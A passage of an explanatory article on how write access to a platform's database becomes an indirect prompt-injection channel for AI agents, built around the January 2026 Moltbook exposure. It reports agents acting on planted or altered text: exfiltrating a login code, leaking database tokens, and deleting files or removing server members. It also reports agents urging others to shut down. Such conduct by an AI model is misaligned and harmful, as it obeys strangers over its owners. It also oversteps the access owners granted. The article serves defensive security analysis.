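# Why write access to a platform's content store becomes a prompt-injection channel when AI agents read that content

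## Background: content stores, agents and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model acts on them as if they came from someone entitled to give them. With a plain chatbot, the result is often just a strange answer. An agent can do more damage because it is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line, and it takes several steps towards a goal, often with nobody checking each one.

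Much of the text agents read comes from forum posts, support tickets, shared documents and instruction files on online platforms. A platform keeps this text in a content store, the database or file store it uses to serve pages to people and data to programs. Anyone who can change the store can change what many agents read. This became a practical concern in January 2026, when Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left its database exposed.

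### How a platform stores and serves text

A forum typically stores each post as a row in a database table, with columns for the author, the time and the text. The platform's software, called the application layer, builds a page from the matching rows when a visitor opens a thread and adds a row when a member posts. Before storing anything, it checks who is making the request, whether that account has posted too often, and whether the text meets the site's content rules.

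Databases treat reading, adding, changing and deleting a row as separate operations, and a platform can grant permission for each separately. On an ordinary forum, anyone may read, members may add posts and edit their own, and only the operator's staff can alter somebody else's. The term "write access" covers both posting and editing, but posting only adds a message to a thread, while permission to edit any record lets someone change what existing members appear to have written.

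Some platforms put their own software between the visitor and the database, while others let the visitor's browser send requests without it. *Securing your data*, a guide from Supabase, which hosts databases for app developers, describes both arrangements. In the first, the developer runs server-side functions that receive each request and decide what to do with it. In the second, the app in the visitor's browser sends requests to the database through a ready-made interface, using a "publishable key" that identifies the project and that any visitor can see. The database's own rules then have to determine which requests to refuse, and Supabase considers the key safe to expose only if the developer has turned on row-level security.

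Row-level security is a set of database rules that decide, record by record, who may read or change what. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains how this works in a widely used open-source database. A table starts out with no such rules, so a user with general permission to read or update it can do so for every row. Once the owner switches row security on, the database hides every row and rejects every change until the owner writes a policy allowing it. A policy is a true-or-false test applied to each row, for instance whether the name in the author column matches the current user. Reading and changing can have different tests, so a forum can let everyone view every post while each member modifies only their own. Database superusers and, normally, the table's owner bypass these policies. Supabase's secret keys do too, so the company tells developers never to put them in a browser.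 Supabase's *Row Level Security* also warns developers that until their test suite passes, they don't know whether their policies do what they intended. A policy can restrict a column to permitted values (PostgreSQL's example allows five), but nobody can write such a list for the free text of a forum post. Even a correct policy can therefore check who is writing a post but not what the text asks a reader to do.

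### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, works. Agents generally share its basic cycle. Software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The standing instructions include the system prompt, which an operator sets before any conversation begins. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

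The context window is all the text the model receives at one of these steps, and it has a fixed maximum size. Each prompt in the loop contains the whole of the previous one, so a forum post that the agent fetched at the second step is still there at the twentieth, unless the software has compressed the history to save room.

Developers label the parts of a prompt. Bolin explains that each message in OpenAI's format has a role, and that the roles rank, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and assistant. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a format in which the output of a developer's own tools goes back to the model inside a user message, in a block marked as a tool result. A stranger's forum post can therefore arrive in the same kind of message as the user's own request, with a label marking it as a tool result.

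The loop has one hard boundary. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a structured request, and ordinary software carries it out. That software can still block the email or the file deletion, no matter how much a piece of text has influenced the model.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), uses the term for cases where the software appends that user's instructions to more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. For example, a customer might try to persuade a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's refund rules.

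An indirect prompt injection places instructions in material that an agent reads, rather than in its user's prompt. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it, and the model treats that line as an instruction. The candidate needs no account on the recruiter's system. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only has to place content somewhere in the agent's information environment, such as in a database record.

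David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program led into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The idea helps to distinguish injection from ordinary bad content. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied sellers who control only the text attached to their own product. The sellers' text directed the agent to build its personal advice around that product, without changing any facts about the product or giving the agent new permissions. With GPT-5 as the assistant, this raised the rate at which simulated users chose the product by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on the test environment. Real buyers may well behave differently, but the case shows that an injection need not involve a lie or a forbidden action. The sellers directed other people's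 agents through descriptions they had permission to publish.

### The 2023 paper

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for*, which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" as companies were starting to connect chatbots to search engines and email. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing a retrieved page resembles running a program from an unknown source. They listed social media posts among the places where an attacker might leave text for a model to find.

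They tested the idea on a mock chat application they built, whose search, email and memory tools returned only prepared content, and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. For Bing Chat they used a browser sidebar that could read whatever page was open, and they kept the test pages on their own machine, off the public web. Planted text steered both systems, and in most cases the model kept following it for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat blocked some requests when a user typed them but not when they came from a page.

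In one experiment, the mock application saved part of an injected text to its memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, when the stored text began to influence it again. The attack was less effective against GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, where the planted text lost much of its effect inside larger programs. These demonstrations used systems from early 2023 and did not include success rates, so they show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

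### Stored cross-site scripting, and how far the comparison goes

Web developers have dealt for decades with a similar problem called cross-site scripting, in which a website delivers an attacker's code to other people's browsers. MITRE's *CWE-79*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines a stored variant in which a site saves dangerous data in a database, message forum or other trusted store, and later reads it back into the pages it serves. Every visitor's browser then runs the code, which most often steals the cookies that keep visitors logged in.

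Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, drew the parallel with agents explicitly. They divide a stored injection into four stages:

- injection, when the text enters the system;
- persistence, while it lies in storage;
- incorporation, when a later session loads it into the context window;
- activation, when it changes what the agent does.

As with a stored script, the text has no effect until something loads it, and the attacker can have left long before then. Xie and colleagues considered an agent's own memory, files and connected applications, and an attacker who works only through normal channels. They left out attackers who can write to the store directly. Such an attacker could insert the text more easily, and the remaining stages look much the same.

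The comparison holds for delivery. Hostile text written once reaches every later reader and takes effect with that reader's permissions, whether those come from a visitor's login or an agent's access to a mailbox.

Prompt injection has no equivalent of the main defence against script injection, which is to encode special characters on output. A browser follows a formal grammar in which certain characters mark the start of code. MITRE's entry gives the example of a chat message containing a heart typed as "<3". If the site encodes the angle bracket, the browser displays the heart instead of treating the bracket as code. The same step stops an injected script from running, and MITRE rates it the most effective protection. Plain language has no such character to encode. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to applications that put developers' instructions and third-party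 data into one natural-language context without a reliable boundary. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

Browsers also limit the damage a malicious script can do. Under the same-origin policy, a script on one site should not be able to access the data the browser holds for another. An agent has no built-in equivalent, and what it can access depends on the tools its operator has connected. If an agent reads a forum and also manages a mailbox, a forum post can influence what the agent does in the mailbox.

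Two differences favour the defender. First, a browser runs a script automatically, while a model might not act on a sentence it reads. When Xie and colleagues tested five models, stored text that reached a later session changed the agent's behaviour about 65% of the time on average. In the online-shopping tests, the rate ranged from 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to 100% for GLM-5.1. Second, the agent's loop has a boundary where the model's output is only a request, which software can reject.

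### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a forum thread of forty posts about a squeaky bicycle. One post gives sensible advice on chain oil, then asks any AI reading the thread to mention in its summary that penguins cannot fly. The agent requests the thread, its software fetches it, and all forty posts enter the context window. Something could intervene at seven points in this process. If nothing does, the user may receive a decent summary with a stray remark about penguins.

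1. When the member submits the post, the application layer can reject it because the account is suspicious or the text breaks a content rule. A list of banned phrases will not catch much, since, as David C points out, there are endless ways to reword a request.
2. At the database, row-level security would stop the member from slipping the sentence into somebody else's post. Here the member is writing under their own name, so the rules let it through.
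3. While the post sits in the store, a moderator can remove it. If that happens before an agent fetches the thread, the sentence has no effect at all.
4. When the agent's software receives the thread, it can drop the suspect post or mark the whole thread as data. David C cites work at Microsoft in which such marking made injection harder, though not impossible.
5. The model itself may disregard the sentence, or report it as a curiosity. Developers train models to put genuine instructions ahead of text that only looks like one.
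6. When the model requests a tool call, the software can refuse it. This would matter a great deal if the sentence had asked for an email. David C passes on a simple rule for such cases: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. But the penguins need no tool. They travel in the summary, which is exactly what the agent is supposed to produce.
7. When the summary arrives, the user may notice that penguins have nothing to do with bicycles. Praise for one brand of chain oil would be much harder to spot, and an agent that passes its summary straight to another program has no such reader.

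Logs of what the agent read and did would come too late to protect this summary, but they could help someone find the post before the next agent fetches it.

Responsibility for these points is split between the forum's operator, who can't choose which tools a visiting agent has, and the agent's developer, who can't control who has write access to the forum's records. NIST advises developers to design the system on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious actors can and will produce malicious output.

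## The Moltbook database exposure of January 2026

Moltbook is a Reddit-like internet forum for AI agents, which post in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote on them. Humans are only supposed to watch. It opened on 28 January 2026. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that its creator, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, wanted his agent to do more than answer email, so he and the agent coded a site where bots could spend their spare time. The agent seems to have written the code, since Schlicht announced on X that he "didn't write one line of code", according to a Reuters story republished by Carrier Management (2026). Programmers call it vibe coding when a person describes the software and an AI model writes it.

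Many of Moltbook's members run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program created by Peter Steinberger. It runs on the owner's computer, where it can manage files and connect to messaging apps. Once an owner has signed an agent up to Moltbook, a timer called a heartbeat brings it back to the site by waking it at intervals to carry out standing tasks without a new request. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) gives a default interval of 30 minutes, while *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives four hours or more. In either case, a post on Moltbook could reach a program with access to the owner's files when the owner had requested nothing and might not be watching.

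In March 2026, Meta bought the site for an undisclosed sum. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, the deal brought Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr into Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit.

### A public key and an unguarded database

Moltbook kept its posts, accounts and private messages in a database hosted by Supabase, and the code of its web pages contained the project's publishable key. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that finding such a key does not by itself indicate a security problem. But Moltbook had no row-level security, so anyone with the key had administrator access to the database. Wiz's researchers discovered this within minutes while browsing the site as ordinary visitors.

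Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist in Australia, found the same fault independently of Wiz, and 404 Media made it public on 31 January in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. O'Reilly had already offered Schlicht help with the site's security and recalled him answering, "I'm just going to give everything to AI." After a day without another reply, O'Reilly came across the open database. 404 Media's staff looked at the exposed list of agents' keys themselves and, with O'Reilly's permission, used what he had shown them to update his Moltbook account.

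O'Reilly thought that Moltbook had either never turned on row-level security for its table of agents or had not written any policies for it. Missing policies alone would not explain the exposure, because PostgreSQL, the database software that Supabase hosts, would then have blocked all access to the table. Moltbook had probably never turned the protection on, although a policy that gave everyone access would have had the same effect. Wiz traced the problem to a single configuration setting, and O'Reilly thought that two short database statements would have protected the keys.

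Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, told Nolan that Wiz had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications (*Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, 2026).

### What Wiz could read and change

The open database held around 4.75 million records. The most sensitive table listed the roughly 1.5 million registered agents, each with the token it used to prove its identity to Moltbook. Anyone who copied a token could post and send messages as that agent. O'Reilly gave the example of Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI with 1.9 million followers on X. A stranger could have used Karpathy's agent to promote a crypto scam in his name.

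Wiz also found about 35,000 email addresses, but 29,631 of them came from a list of early sign-ups for a developer product, not from people with agents on the site. That leaves roughly the "more than 6,000" owners' addresses in the Reuters story, so the two figures are probably counts of different things.

Moltbook had stored 4,060 private conversations between agents without encryption. Some contained working credentials for other companies' services, including OpenAI keys in plain text, so the fault at Moltbook also exposed accounts on those services.

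Wiz could change any post on the site using only the publishable key, without a stolen token. The changes went straight into the table of posts without passing through the application layer.

### The repair by the clock

Moltbook and Wiz closed the database in stages during the night of 31 January. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer by direct message on X |
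| 22:06 | Wiz reports that outsiders can read the table of agents |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still rewrite posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks writing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the list of early sign-ups |
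| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the last tables |

Moltbook finished its repairs just under three hours after the report, which is fast for a Saturday night. But for 75 minutes after the first fix, anyone with the public key could still rewrite posts. The first two fixes covered records that outsiders should never have been able to see. Posts are public, so a stranger's ability to read them did not indicate a problem, and permission to change them had to be checked separately. Moltbook closed the gap 13 minutes after Wiz made that check.

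The heartbeat interval, which sets how often an agent visits, partly determines how much could have happened in 75 minutes. An agent on a half-hour timer would have visited two or three times, while one on a four-hour timer would probably have missed the period.

Those 75 minutes were only the end of the period when outsiders could write to the database. No public account establishes when that period began. If it began on the day of the launch, outsiders could have edited posts for three to four days.

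Securing the table of agents also did not invalidate tokens that someone might already have copied. Moltbook dealt with those by going offline and resetting every agent's key, as VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* describes. Li says the shutdown lasted about 44 hours and ended on 3 February, but dates its start to 31 January in one place and 1 February in another; only the later date fits that length and end date. A copied token would presumably have kept working for some hours after Wiz's last fix.

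### Did anyone else alter a post?

Wiz replaced the title and text of one live post with a notice that this was a disclosure test. The researchers then couldn't restore the original because the fix they had requested had locked them out too. Moltbook's team deleted the post a few hours later.

The test proved that a stranger could rewrite someone else's post on the live site. It did not test prompt injection, since the notice contained no instructions and Wiz did not report measuring which agents read it or what they did next. Wiz listed prompt injection among the things an attacker could have attempted, which is a sensible inference from the write access and language models' known vulnerability to it.

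Wiz also did not establish whether anyone had accessed the database earlier. It wrote that the exposure raised questions about the integrity of all the posts, votes and karma scores (the site's measure of reputation) from the period, but it did not answer them. Wiz and O'Reilly had each found the fault within days of the launch, without much difficulty, so it would not be surprising if someone else had too. No evidence of tampering appears to have come out since, but little can be concluded from that, because the best evidence would be the database's own logs, and none from those days seem to be public.

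The posts themselves are a poor substitute for logs because ordinary members were already publishing injections under their own names. Li cites a finding by the Simula Research Laboratory that 2.6% of the site's content contained them. SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network* covers similar work by the security firm Permiso, which saw agents telling other agents to delete their accounts and running schemes to push up cryptocurrency prices. Permiso thought these actors were targeting the agents rather than the infrastructure, which may be true of the cases it saw. But hostile text in an old post could have come from the post's author or from an intruder, and readers can't tell which from the text alone. A subtle change by an intruder would be even harder to notice.

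Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* provides better evidence on whether Moltbook's agents would act on what they read. It reported that over 1,000 agents, in more than 70 countries, had acted on a harmless instruction in ordinary posts. Those posts were new and unaltered, but an agent fetching a thread receives an edited post in the same form as any other, so there is little reason to expect that it would have treated one more cautiously.

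### How many agents were within reach

In *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, Roytburg (2026) warned that "potentially millions of agents" could pick up and act on an instruction inserted into a post. The public figures don't support anywhere near that many.

Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, and the resulting average of 88 agents per owner became the most quoted fact about the site. But registration was free and unlimited. Nagli told Nolan that he could register a million agents in minutes, and Huamani reports that Nagli had his own agent do so. Neither article makes clear whether the 1.5 million includes those agents. If it does, one researcher's test accounts for two thirds of the membership, and the average without it would be about 29.

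Far fewer accounts were ever active. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), which has the count closest in time to the exposure, reports that 20,894 agents had published at least one post by 2 February and that many owners had registered an agent without ever configuring or activating it. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 120,811 accounts that posted over the 40 days from 27 January to 9 March. Roughly 100,000 of those accounts therefore appear to have first posted after the database was secured, so an estimate of who was at risk in January should exclude them.

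Later figures are larger still and even less relevant to the exposure. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that 184,909 accounts had posted or commented by 6 October, about 12% of those registered. The number of accounts active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch period and then fell more than tenfold.

Even an active account might not have an agent behind it. Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, told Reuters that the fault let anyone post, bot or not, and that the site did not verify identity. People could also pose as agents when posting through the normal interface. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 175,036 accounts over 61 days, acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish autonomous agents from accounts that a person directs or operates.

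Li tried to use timing to distinguish agents running by themselves from agents prompted by people. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, and a person prompting it will tend to disrupt them. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 means regular posting, which Li took as a sign of an agent running by itself, and 15.3% of accounts fell in that range. Another 54.8% were above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence. The rest were in between.

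The main check on this method was the shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected accounts with an attentive human to come back first. In one passage, Li reports that they did, with irregular posters making up 87.7% of authors in the first six hours. In another, Li writes that agents on timers resumed before the human operators re-engaged. This contradiction weakens the check. On the other side of the dispute, Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* accepts that many famous posts were fakes but argues that the volume of posts, among other signals, makes it credible that bots wrote much of the site.

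Prompt injection depends more on whether a model reads the posts than on who wrote them. If an owner tells an OpenClaw agent at irregular times to post something funny on Moltbook, Li's method would probably class the account as human-influenced, yet the agent may still read the forum and still has access to its owner's files. A simple script that posts adverts every ten minutes would look fully autonomous, but no text on the site could inject it, because it contains no model to read the text. The 15.3% is therefore not an estimate of the share of accounts that were vulnerable.

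The number of owners is probably a better guide to the possible harm than the number of agents. An attacker wants the files and accounts that an agent can use, and eighty agents belonging to one person may well share the same computer and mailbox. The 17,000 owners and the 20,894 accounts that had posted by 2 February are different kinds of count, but they suggest a similar scale. Agents that read without posting would raise the true figure, while scripts, dormant accounts and people posing as agents would lower it. The evidence supports little more than Wiz's description of content "consumed by thousands of AI agents".

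## What the power to edit a store adds to the power to post in it

A stranger who rewrites a forum post has no rights over anyone's mailbox. The new text can affect a mailbox only through a chain of arrangements, each reasonable enough on its own.

### The chain of trust

- The owner lends the agent permissions, such as access to a mailbox or a folder of files.
- The agent relies on the platform to deliver what its members wrote.
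- The platform relies on its database, and builds its pages from whatever rows are there.
- The database accepts requests from anyone who holds a working key, within whatever rules the operator has set.

Most of these links have a check. The mail service checks the agent's login, the agent's software can check that it has reached the real forum, and the database checks the key. All of these checks can succeed even when a stranger's sentence in the table of posts leads the agent to send a message from the owner's account. The mail service receives a valid login and an ordinary request to send a message, and nothing in the request shows that it was prompted by a row in somebody else's database.

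*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case that starts with an email. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent hands the job to a finance agent without passing on that the task was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays. It can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that an email led the agent beyond what its user had authorised. The paper compares six places where a developer could put a check and finds a recurring trade-off. Moving a check away from the model and closer to the mailbox or bank account gives it more power to enforce a decision but less information about the task, often only the identity of the credential holder.

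*DelegateGuard* (2026) traces the problem to the owner's end of the chain, where a subtask inherits more authority than it needs and keeps it too long. An agent that browses a forum while logged in to its owner's email fits that description.

An agent also can't easily use a platform to check whether that platform can be trusted. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting, often with hostile intent, with OpenClaw agents that had email, file storage and accounts on the chat service Discord. One researcher emailed two agents, posing as their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly disbelieved the email, but they confirmed their view by asking the Discord account, and a thief in control of it would have given the same reassuring answer. An agent that checked a suspicious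 Moltbook post by looking up its author on Moltbook would have the same problem, because the answer would come from the database that held the post.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an early case of this kind of failure, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, so Tymshare had given it permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

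A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, so the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

No single part of the system was clearly at fault. Hardy pointed out that the output code was correct when written and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected that file but left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file.

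An agent with an owner's permissions and a stranger's text in its context window is in a similar position to Hardy's compiler. Surapani and colleagues note three differences. A model's decision is probabilistic, whereas the compiler would presumably have overwritten the billing file every time. The agent's authority comes through a longer chain of people, companies and programs. And the hostile request arrives inside a document, while Hardy's user supplied a file name openly.

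*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an agent that uses its own permissions to fetch something its user isn't allowed to have, such as a list of everyone's salaries. That is closer to Hardy's story, and the remedy is fairly clear: restrict the agent to its user's permissions. This does much less against a hostile forum post, because the user is fully entitled to the mailbox that the person who wrote the post has no right to access.

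### What a poster can already do

An attacker doesn't need write access to other people's records to put hostile text in front of agents. Members can post it themselves, and on Moltbook they did. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites an assessment that flagged 506 injections in the site's first 72 hours, and a finding that one actor was behind most of the activity that researchers observed. This raises the question of whether an intruder in the database gains anything that a free account doesn't provide. Two cases from the summer of 2025 show what an attacker can do with an ordinary contribution.

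The first concerned Comet, a web browser from Perplexity with a built-in AI agent. Brave, a competing browser maker, demonstrated an attack that Chaikin and Sahib describe in *Agentic Browser Security* (2025). A user clicked a button to summarise a Reddit thread, and Comet followed instructions contained in one of the comments. It collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from the user's open Gmail account, then published both in a reply to the comment. That was enough for the commenter to take over the user's Perplexity account. The user did nothing after the first click, and the attacker needed only the ability to comment on Reddit.

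Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, but a later one appeared to work, and Brave published the details on 20 August. Chaikin and Sahib then added that further testing showed the problem was still not fully solved. Brave had a commercial interest in the comparison, and The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* notes that Brave's own assistant faces similar challenges.

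Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, summarises the second case, a scenario from a team at General Analysis. A developer asks Cursor, an AI coding tool, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor is connected to the company's Supabase database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to tools, and its database role is exempt from row-level security. One customer's ticket contains instructions, which the agent follows by copying private access tokens from another table into the ticket, where the customer can read them.

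Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but accepts that the agent in this scenario had higher privileges. The tokens were exposed either way. Supabase also says that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. Like Brave's, this attack was a demonstration with no known victims.

The customer had permission to submit a ticket, and the agent's permissions were wide enough that submitting one became a way to read a private table. The power to edit someone else's ticket would have added little here, so the objection is right to that extent. Editing matters more where an agent, or the people around it, would be somewhat cautious about a stranger's new post.

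### A borrowed name and a borrowed place in the feed

When Wiz rewrote a live post on Moltbook, it changed only the title and text. Such an edit leaves the original author's name on the post, so readers would attribute the new words to someone who didn't write them.

Some evidence suggests that agents give weight to names. In one of the *Agents of Chaos* tests, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's and tried to give orders to an agent called Ash. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed, and refused. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name and complied with requests to delete its files and reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues mention that several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before this attempt succeeded, so agents don't believe every name.

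Editing a post in the database would get past the check that protected Ash in the first channel, because the altered post would still carry the real author's ID. This is an inference from how platforms store posts, and Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

Experiments on persuasion give more limited support. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that the same answer shifted models' judgments much more when it was attributed to human experts than to friends or other language models. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), prestigious sources moved four models towards clearly false claims, but made them more resistant to claims phrased in absolute terms. Both studies measured what models concluded, not whether they would carry out an instruction. The typical author on Moltbook is also at best another language model, a kind of source that had less influence than human experts in the first study.

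An edited post also keeps its votes, and therefore its position in any feed that ranks posts by votes. Position seems to matter a good deal to agents. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) simulated a feed modelled on Moltbook and found that a post's position, more than its visible likes, determined whether agents paid attention to it. Some likes helped a well-placed post, but additional likes made no consistent difference. In another simulation, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 70% of agents' engagement went to the first three posts in the feed. The study cautions that the size of this effect may not be reliable, since a model receives the feed as one long input while a person scrolls through it. It also found that attributing news to a celebrity increased engagement only modestly, which suggests that an intruder would gain more from a post's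 position than from its author's fame.

Neither simulation included an edited post. Taking over a post's high position also helps only if agents read a ranked feed. If they read the newest posts first, a new post from a new account would do better than an edit to a popular post from last week.

### Changing what people have already approved

A moderator who has approved a thread has little reason to check it again. If someone then edits a post, the thread stays approved even though the moderator never saw the new text. This advantage of edit access is better supported by evidence than the others, although none of that evidence comes from a forum.

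In July 2025, Check Point Research reported a flaw in Cursor, the coding tool from the support-ticket case. Cursor asked users to approve an external tool's configuration only once, so someone could later replace the approved configuration with a harmful one, and Cursor would run it without asking. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the public record of the flaw, the attacker needed write permission on a shared code repository or the user's machine, and version 1.3 fixed the problem. The case shows that an approval can remain in force after the approved content changes, but it provides little evidence about prompt injection, because the altered file contained a command for ordinary software to run and no model had to misread anything.

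A second test in *Agents of Chaos* did involve text that a model had to interpret. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. Later, the researcher added new rules and reminded Ash to check it. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down. When asked to enforce a list of banned members that the researcher had added, it removed people from the server. It also shared the link with another agent without being told to.

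By contrast, an agent in the same study refused, through many variations, to publish a fake system announcement designed to make other agents misbehave. These are single cases that differ in more than one respect, so they can't show how often either outcome would occur. But they fit the idea that an agent may be less guarded about a document it has already accepted than about a new demand from a stranger.

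The gap between checking and acting can also be very short. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveys work on agents that check a file or web page and then act after it has changed. It finds only two papers on this problem, one of which showed that it was common across ten open-source browser agents.

Many forums let members edit their own posts, so an ordinary member could change a post after a moderator has read it. Write access to the store lets an attacker do the same to another person's post, and so use a reputation the attacker did not earn. The change might also leave no "edited" label if the platform's application layer adds that label. This last point is an inference, and it depends on how a particular platform records edits.

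### Limits, filters and reach

Wiz bypassed the application layer on the live site, which is direct evidence that an intruder can do so. It is less clear how much this would have helped an attacker on Moltbook. Registration was unlimited and there were no identity checks, so a persistent attacker could have posted freely through ordinary accounts.

The advantage of editing the store should be larger on a platform that restricts new accounts and screens what they post. If the platform checks text only when an account posts it, text written directly to the store bypasses the check. Word filters are easy to evade anyway, so the larger gain probably comes from avoiding limits on how much one account can post.

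An edit, like a new post, reaches every agent that later fetches it. But someone with write access to the whole store can choose the records that agents already read most and change many of them at once, while a member can add to threads and hope that agents find the addition. Wiz's access to every post on Moltbook shows that this was possible there. Any estimate of how many more agents it would have influenced is an inference.

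*Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the choice of place affects agents' behaviour as well as the reach of an attack. The researchers put the same unsafe instruction in different parts of the material that an agent read during a task. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed it 2.6 times as often when it appeared in a software project's documentation as when it appeared in the code or data files. The pattern varied between models, and ordinary user content is not always the weakest position. In a different set of tasks with the older GPT-4o, the instruction worked best in web pages and reviews, and members of the public often write reviews.

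### When write access is worse than a leak

Wiz concluded from Moltbook that write access is a far greater risk than data exposure alone. It argued that someone who can change content can manipulate what agents read, and that an injected prompt can then spread from one agent to others.

This argument is most convincing for agents with powerful tools and little supervision. Tran observes that a successful injection may give the attacker whatever permissions the agent has, including access to inboxes, files and connected services. Moltbook's database did not contain its members' inboxes, so an intruder could not have obtained them just by copying it, but might have reached some by altering what the agents read.

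A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, shows how much supervision matters. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a way for another browser extension to make the agent read a user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user had switched on a mode that lets the agent act without asking. The user's choice of mode would matter in the same way if the attack came through an altered post. Asking for approval is only a partial safeguard. Supabase recommends approving each tool call by hand but warns that user fatigue "will happen".

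If an agent can only summarise, or a careful person checks each action, an altered post is more likely to lead to a bad summary than a stolen file. Leaked credentials are usually worse in those conditions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) treats the confused deputy and token theft as separate threats. An injection may fail because the attacker has to get an agent to misuse its authority. An attacker who steals a token can use that authority directly from another computer, without fooling a model, until the token expires or someone revokes it.

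Moltbook also shows that the power to edit a store and the power to post in it are not fully separate. The exposed data included agents' tokens, so anyone who could read the database could have used a token to post under that agent's name. Those posts would have gone through the normal interface, so securing the table of posts would not have stopped them.

The private messages also contained credentials for other companies' services. An OpenAI key copied from a message would still have worked after Moltbook repaired its database and reset its own tokens, because only OpenAI or the key's owner could cancel it. The leak was probably the more serious exposure for owners whose agents had shared such keys, but Wiz's ranking makes sense for an owner whose agent read the forum every half hour, unsupervised and with access to a mailbox.

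## When the store also holds the agents' instructions

When an agent is asked to summarize a forum thread, an injection in a post works only if the model mistakes it for an instruction. But platforms also publish text for agents to follow, such as checklists and setup guides, and companies store their own assistants' system prompts in databases. If an attacker changes any of this text, the model can work as its developers intended and still do what the attacker wants.

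### Text to read and text to follow

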